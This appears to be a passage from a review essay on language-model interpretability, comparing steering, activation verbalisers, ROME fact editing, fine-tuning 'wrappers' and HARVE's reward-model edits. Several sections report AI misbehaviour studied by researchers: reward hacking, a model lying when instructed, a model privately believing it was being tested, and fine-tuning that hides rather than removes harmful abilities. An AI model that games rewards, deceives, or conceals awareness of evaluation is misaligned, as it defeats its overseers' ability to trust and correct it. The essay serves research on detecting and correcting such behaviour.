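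Where an investigation starts is a better criterion than scale, which the February version uses and which doesn't settle these cases. Researchers using a probe choose a concept and then look for it in the network, while those using a sparse autoencoder decompose the activations first and then work out what the pieces mean. On this reading, the search for attention heads involved in lying and Gurnee and Tegmark's search for neurons both start top-down and end with particular components. "Bottom-up" and "top-down" then describe steps in an investigation, and a single study can contain both.

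Neither 2024 version develops this into a method. Zhao and colleagues compare the uses of the two views, and concede in the February version that neither view can yet uncover the root causes of a model's biases.

### Cleaning concept vectors with sparse autoencoders

The group later tried to combine the two. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, start from the problem that concept vectors pick up irrelevant differences between the two sets of texts. They use a sparse autoencoder to strengthen the relevant part in four steps:

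1. Run every activation through the autoencoder, which gives the activity aⱼ of each feature j.
2. Score each feature by |mean(aⱼ⁺) − mean(aⱼ⁻)| / (σ₊² + σ₋²), where σ₊² and σ₋² are its variances in the two sets. A high score means that the feature separates the sets reliably.
3. Multiply the activity of the k best features by a factor m, leave the others alone, and turn the result back into an activation. Add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct.
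4. Compute a probe or a difference-in-means vector from the new activations, and steer with it.

For difference in means, the effect is easy to work out. Everything the method doesn't multiply stays as it was, so the new vector is

v′ = v + (m − 1) Σ Δⱼdⱼ,

where the sum covers the k chosen features, dⱼ is a feature's direction and Δⱼ is the difference in its mean activity between the two sets. The original vector v is still there, noise included. "Denoising" here means outweighing the noise, with values of m from 10 to 100.

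The researchers tested six concepts on Llama-3.1-8B, with 50 prompts each. The success rate is the share of prompts that produced the desired behaviour with steering minus the share that produced it without steering, so it can be negative.

| Concept | Probe | Denoised probe | Difference in means | Denoised difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 10% | 22% | 18% | 24% |
| Corrigibility | 6% | 20% | 28% | 30% |
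| Myopic reward | 14% | 18% | 12% | 18% |
| Amazon reviews | 18% | 22% | 38% | 44% |
| Political speech | 12% | 22% | 20% | 36% |
| Twitter sentiment | −2% | 8% | −2% | 2% |

Denoising did better in all twelve comparisons. The abstract reports improvements of 4 to 16%, but these are percentage points, and the smallest is 2, not 4. With 50 prompts, 2 points is one prompt and 16 points is eight. The denoised versions also had more settings to tune, with 35 combinations of k and m in addition to the steering strength. If the researchers chose the best combination on the same 50 prompts, chance would account for part of the gain.

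The choice between probing and difference in means mattered about as much as the autoencoder. Averaged over the six concepts, the plain probe scored 9.7% and the denoised probe 18.7%, while plain difference in means scored 19.0% without an autoencoder. This fits the claim in the subtitle of AxBench, a 2025 steering benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". Zhao and colleagues cite AxBench for the finding that difference in means is more robust than probing. Their own method doesn't compete directly with simple baselines, because it uses the autoencoder to adjust one rather than replace it. It improves on the better baseline by an average of 6.7 points.

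The researchers also tried the reverse, amplifying features outside the chosen k. Steering generally got worse, as their explanation predicts, but in some cases it hardly changed. They suggest that a concept may be spread over many features, some of which their score misses.

The network's connections provide another link between the two views. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, includes a note titled "Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior". The two-number example shows why such prediction should be possible. If the weights of the later layers give the first number no effect on the output, steering along v = (2, 0) must fail, and anyone who inspected those weights could have predicted it. The bottom-up analysis would then explain a top-down result, which connects the two views more closely than using them side by side.

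### Translating activations into text

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* extends only the top-down side. A probe can answer only the question researchers trained it to answer. A verbaliser is a language model that receives another model's activation, but not the original text, and answers questions about that activation in ordinary words. Researchers can ask it, for example, "What was this person's profession?"

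A small network called an adapter converts the activation into vectors that the verbaliser can process like words. Researchers first train the adapter to help reconstruct the original text, then train the adapter and verbaliser together on about 950,000 questions and answers. To read a different model, they can keep the trained verbaliser and train only a new adapter.

Earlier verbalisers mostly read activations from their own model. When Llama-3.1-8B read its own activations using the new method, its answers scored 0.379 for similarity in meaning to the correct answers, compared with 0.370 for LatentQA, the best earlier method. When the smaller Qwen3-4B read Llama's activations, the score was 0.369. Reading another model's activations therefore lowers the score only slightly, though the improvement over LatentQA is also small.

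Verbalisers have a problem similar to that of probes, because a fluent verbaliser can guess. When the researchers removed the activation in one test, the trained verbaliser still did much better than an untrained one on classification, so part of that score comes from learning what answers usually look like. It remained weak at retrieving specific facts, so it needed the activation for those. The researchers warn against reading the output as "a causal or mechanistic explanation". *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) adds that such descriptions can leave out information or include plausible details that the activation doesn't support.

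In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained one model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. This training rewards informative descriptions but does not directly reward accuracy or clarity. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The team checked these findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques.

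### Whether researchers should still pursue both

Some researchers doubt that bottom-up work is worth the effort. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue for scaling it down in favour of top-down work. Dan Hendrycks is also the last author of *Representation Engineering*, which had called for research on both.

Their main argument is that a useful explanation must compress a leading model's terabytes of weights into something short enough for a person to grasp. Such an explanation will leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They add that meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule.

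The compression argument applies at least as strongly to representation engineering. A single direction for honesty is a much shorter summary of a model than a circuit diagram, and it can fail on rare cases in the same way. The AI Frontiers article also lists saliency maps among failed bottom-up methods. They are a form of feature attribution that Zhao and colleagues wanted mechanistic interpretability to replace. The article's evidence on sparse autoencoders is more damaging. It reports that Google DeepMind gave them lower priority after disappointing results, including a test where they detected harmful intent in users' messages less well than a simple baseline.

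Newer work at the interpretability company Goodfire challenges this pessimism. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that MLP neurons are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable". One of them, Nick Cammarata, goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. His working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, without first untangling them with a sparse autoencoder. He blames the confusing neurons in an influential early image model on its architecture and on weak tools, not on superposition.

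If he is right, the practical case for holistic interpretability is weaker, because it relied on MLP layers being so hard to understand. Top-down methods would still be useful, because a description of every neuron does not directly explain why a model lied in a particular conversation, and a probe or verbaliser may give a first answer much faster.

The large laboratories now put more weight on this kind of speed. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving from ambitious reverse engineering to more immediately useful work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts. It now favours work that can help safety at once or within 6 to 18 months, along with research on model cognition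 "at different levels of abstraction".

One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors need to inspect activations directly. Another is that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Both reasons favour having methods at several levels, as Zhao and colleagues wanted. But Anthropic's team now chooses methods based on what a safety problem requires, and a complete account of the model is no longer its main aim.

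## What the explanations are used for: editing, pruning and alignment

The April version's three uses for explanations (editing, pruning and alignment) test the practical side of the paper's argument. If understanding a mechanism helps people improve a model, they should be able to use the explanation to decide what to change, and the change should work.

### Finding and changing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied how a model completes prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

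1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of "Space Needle", so the model loses track of the subject.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one clean activation, at one token and one layer.

The effect of that activation is p(Seattle, restored) − p(Seattle, corrupted). For a similar prompt, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports that the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. If restoring one activation raised the corrupted run's probability to 0.5, the effect would be 0.499.

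Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single layer-15 activation at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the MLP layers had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

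They tested this by rewriting a fact in one of those MLPs, a method they called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). An MLP's neuron values form a list k, and its second matrix W turns them into the output v = Wk. ROME treats k as a key that identifies the subject and v as the stored information about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it takes three steps:

1. **Find the key.** Put 50 short random texts in front of "Space Needle", run the model on each, and average the neuron values at the last token of the name. This gives k\*.
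2. **Find the new value.** Search for an output v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP produces it at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains the same sort of thing.
3. **Change the matrix.** Replace W with Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*). The matrix C records how neuron values vary together in a sample of Wikipedia text.

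Multiplying out shows that Ŵk\* = v\*, as intended. For any other key k, the output changes by s(v\* − Wk\*), where s = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*). If a subject's key gives s = 0.1, its output changes by a tenth as much as the Space Needle's.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in nearly all cases, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training) on the new fact also inserted it, but reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

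ROME edits one fact at a time, in one direction only. Editing a fact about the Space Needle doesn't change the model's answer to a question about Seattle's landmarks. Meng and colleagues intended ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to update them.

### Whether the explanation guided the edit

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing and editing using averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues compared them fact by fact, on 652 facts that the model GPT-J could complete correctly. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing that fact should work best at the layers with the strongest tracing effect.

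Causal tracing results did not predict how well a fact could be edited. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

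These two percentages exaggerate the result. ROME achieved over 96% of the possible rise in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last. Much of the variation must therefore be between the last layer and the others, which left little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact, where knowing its location ought to help. Across all of them, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

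Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one can override what others contribute. This fits the way layers add to the residual stream, though they point out that later layers also depend on receiving the right input. Their evidence comes from short English prompts and two models, the larger with 6 billion parameters.

The edits in this work succeeded, with an average score of 99% at layer 6, although Zhao and colleagues cite it in both preprint versions as putting the effectiveness of editing into doubt. The work casts doubt on the link from explanation to editing, which is worse for the paper's argument than failed edits would be. Failed edits would show only that the tools need improvement, but these edits succeeded in places the explanation didn't point to, which shows that people can change a model without knowing where it stores the fact.

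Causal tracing still helped to choose the kind of component and the token to edit, but not the layer for a particular fact. Hase and colleagues credit it with revealing the role of the MLPs at the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. Later users can skip tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, did so and applied ROME at a software library's default layer.

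### What happens to related facts

A model successfully edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France and still give its correct height. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests such consequences. Some of its questions require combining the new fact with another one, some use a different name for the subject, and some cover facts that should not change.

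ROME and two other editing methods averaged between 38% and 66%, depending on the model. These scores cover only edits that succeeded on the fact itself and questions the model could already handle before the edit. An unedited model would therefore score 100% on facts that should not change. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL scored 37.6% on other facts about the same subject.

The formula may explain why ROME can do well on similar subjects but badly on the subject it edits. ROME computes its key from the subject's name, so the key distinguishes the Space Needle from other buildings but doesn't distinguish between facts about it. The edited MLP therefore produces roughly the same new output whenever the prompt contains "Space Needle", whether the question is about its city or its height.

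Cohen and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method, which puts the new fact in the prompt after "Imagine that" and leaves the model's weights unchanged. On randomly chosen facts, this scored 82.5% with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, compared with 48.7% for ROME, and it requires no knowledge of the model's mechanisms. In the April version, Zhao and colleagues cite the study only for the milder point that updating related knowledge and preventing forgetting need more investigation.

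Even these scores can make an editing method look better than it is, because they leave out the edits that failed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reran the benchmark on 100 edits to well-known subjects, in models that fill in hidden words and in two ordinary language models. Between 18 and 99 of the edits passed the first check, depending on the model and method. A method can therefore score well on related facts even when most of its edits failed, and the paper warns against comparing such scores directly.

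Zhao and colleagues also describe top-down edits. While the model ran, Hernandez and colleagues changed the vector that represents an entity, which led the model to produce the facts they wanted. Most such edits affect only the current run, and Zhao and colleagues note that researchers have barely studied permanent changes to representations.

### Pruning, and what fine-tuning leaves behind

In the April version, the stated benefit of pruning is better efficiency, but none of the work described in the pruning section makes a model smaller. The section's most important finding is about fine-tuning and fits better under alignment, where it appeared in the February version.

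In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked whether fine-tuning removes a model's earlier abilities or only hides them. They mostly used small models with simple artificial tasks, so that they knew which abilities each model had. In one experiment, they trained a model mainly to count the letter *a* in a string, then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one.

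Jain and colleagues call such a small addition a wrapper. They found three kinds of evidence for it:

- **Pruning.** Removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the ability to count *a* and made the model worse at counting *b*. This held when the fine-tuning used a low learning rate, meaning small steps.
- **Probing.** A linear probe could often still read the number of *a*'s from the fine-tuned model's activations.
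- **Retraining.** The model relearned to count *a* perfectly within about 3,000 steps, while a comparison model that had originally learned to count *b* needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

They also tried models that write children's stories, which they had fine-tuned to avoid plot twists. In one version, 12% of the stories still had a twist after fine-tuning. After 30 steps of retraining, 56% did, compared with 31% for a model that had never seen twists in its original training.

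Training a model not to do something harmful may leave the ability in place, so that later training for an unrelated purpose can bring the behavior back.

Zhao and colleagues overstate the finding when they write that fine-tuning retains "all the capabilities" from earlier training. Jain and colleagues say that it "rarely" alters them, and in some of their experiments higher learning rates changed more of the computation. They used pruning to test their explanation. Their experiment supports the practical claim better than ROME does, because they predicted that fine-tuning had made a small, removable addition and recovered the old ability by removing it. But they knew which abilities to check because they had designed the tasks themselves, and nobody has such a complete list of a commercial model's abilities.

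The April version also puts representation fine-tuning under pruning. This method leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a small set of trained parameters that alter its representations. Zhao and colleagues report that one version trains one thirty-second as many parameters as LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to the weights. That reduces the resources needed to adapt a model but doesn't shrink it. Representation fine-tuning is closer to steering, except that it learns how to change the representations instead of using a fixed concept vector.

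### Biased heads and lying heads

Zhao and colleagues describe two alignment studies that trace an unwanted behaviour to particular attention heads. In *Bias A-head?* (2023), Yi Yang and colleagues gave each head in a pretrained model a bias score for a specific stereotype. To check that they had identified the right heads, they compared how attention scores changed in biased and ordinary heads. Disabling the biased heads reduced the model's gender bias.

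This shows that the heads contribute to the bias that Yang and colleagues measured, but not that they are the only source or the best place to intervene. Hase and colleagues make this point about confirming any location by changing it, since a change elsewhere might have the same effect. Zhao and colleagues criticise prompt-based tests of bias for capturing only biases that people already recognise, and the same criticism applies here because the method starts from a stereotype that researchers have already chosen.

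In *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023), Campbell, Ren and Guo instructed a model to answer true-or-false questions dishonestly. They trained linear probes on the activations of its attention heads to tell true from false, and used the probes to select heads. They then replaced those heads' activations with activations from honest runs, much as causal tracing restores clean activations, and this changed the model's answers. They found several such heads across five layers.

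The intervention makes this stronger evidence than probing alone, but it covers only a narrow behaviour. The model lied because the prompt told it to, so the heads may be involved in following that instruction. A model that misleads people without being told to might use other components. A true-or-false question is also much simpler than a misleading explanation in a long conversation.

Zhao and colleagues concede that neither view has found the root causes of bias. The study of biased heads, for example, identifies heads that carry a stereotype but doesn't show which training examples put it there or why the model came to rely on it.

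### HARVE: editing a reward model

Du's group has since applied the idea to the alignment process. Developers often train a reward model to score answers the way people would, and then train a language model to get high scores. The language model may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring, for example by sounding authoritative. Researchers call this reward hacking. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edits the reward model so that answers that exploit these flaws score lower. The ACL Anthology lists the paper in the main proceedings of EMNLP 2026, a conference on natural language processing.

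The reward models in question compute a score r = w·h, where h is the model's final activation for a prompt and answer, and w is a learned scoring vector. HARVE changes only w:

1. Choose the three or four kinds of flaw that the reward model handles worst.
2. For each kind, take the training pairs in which the model scored the flawed answer above the good one. Average the difference h(flawed) − h(good) and scale it to length 1.
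3. Find the subspace that contains all these directions. If the columns of U are directions of length 1 at right angles that span it, then P = UUᵀ projects any vector onto the subspace.
4. Replace w with w′ = w − αPw, where α sets the strength.

Suppose w = (3, 4), a good answer has h = (1, 2) and a flawed one has h = (3, 1). The flawed answer ranks higher, with a score of 13 to the good answer's 11. The difference between the activations is (2, −1), and the part of w along it is (0.8, −0.4). With α = 1, w′ is (2.2, 4.4) and both answers score 11. With α = 1.25, w′ is (2, 4.5) and the good answer ranks higher, with a score of 11 to 10.5.

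The tie at α = 1 is expected, because removing the whole component makes the average score difference zero for the pairs that fooled the model. Reversing the preference takes an α above 1. Liu and colleagues describe HARVE as removing the component, but they chose values between 1.10 and 2.50 for their eight models, so the edited models penalise what they used to reward.

To test the method, Liu and colleagues built RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs of good and flawed answers covering 13 patterns of reward hacking. The patterns fall into five groups: false or unsupported authority, broken reasoning, excessive agreement with the user, answers to a different question, and polished writing that hides mistakes. For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers, and GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to include one flaw, keeping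 the length nearly the same. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark.

Before editing, the eight open reward models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of the test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. They did much worse on some patterns. For example, one model preferred the good answer only 21% of the time when the flawed answer left out appropriate caveats. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the good answer. "Fine-tuned" is the better of two versions that Liu and colleagues trained on benchmark pairs mixed with general data.

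| Reward model | α | Targeted patterns: original | Fine-tuned | HARVE | Other patterns: original | HARVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 (0.6B) | 1.25 | 53.2 | 58.4 | 85.5 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| InternLM2 (1.8B) | 1.10 | 58.9 | 62.5 | 78.9 | 74.2 | 75.4 |
| GRM Llama 3.2 (3B) | 1.25 | 46.5 | 54.3 | 82.9 | 84.8 | 84.4 |
| Skywork V2 Llama 3.2 (3B) | 1.25 | 75.1 | 76.9 | 92.4 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
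| RM-Mistral (7B) | 2.50 | 67.9 | 84.5 | 90.3 | 72.3 | 76.5 |
| FsfairX Llama 3 (8B) | 1.75 | 57.5 | 71.5 | 87.0 | 75.7 | 76.6 |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1.10 | 65.9 | 73.6 | 84.4 | 91.2 | 89.6 |
| InternLM2 (20B) | 1.60 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 88.4 | 82.8 | 80.9 |

HARVE improved every model on the targeted patterns and always beat fine-tuning there. The average gains in the table are 24.0 points over the original models and 16.6 over fine-tuning, though the paper's text gives 21.1 and 13.7. Liu and colleagues also write that all eight models improved on the other patterns, but three models got slightly worse. Fine-tuning did slightly better than HARVE on those patterns, averaging 82.1% against 80.9%.

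GPT-5-mini wrote the flawed answers for the targeted patterns in both the training and the test pairs, so some of the gain may come from recognising its style. The average score on another benchmark, RM-Bench, rose by 5.3 points, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. However, Liu and colleagues considered RM-Bench scores when choosing α, so it isn't an independent test. Some scores within the average also fell, such as the GRM model's mathematics score, which went from 36% to 29%.

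HARVE belongs to the top-down view. It finds directions by comparing activations on two sets of answers, like a difference-in-means concept vector, without identifying a circuit. Unlike most steering, it permanently changes a weight vector. It also avoids the problem that Hase and colleagues found with ROME. No layers come between the activation h and the score, so the formula gives the exact effect of changing w on any given answer.

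That advantage depends on having a simple scoring vector to edit. HARVE leaves the rest of the reward model unchanged and doesn't explain why that part represents flawed answers as it does. Liu and colleagues did not train a language model with an edited reward model, so it is unknown whether the better scores would lead to better behaviour.
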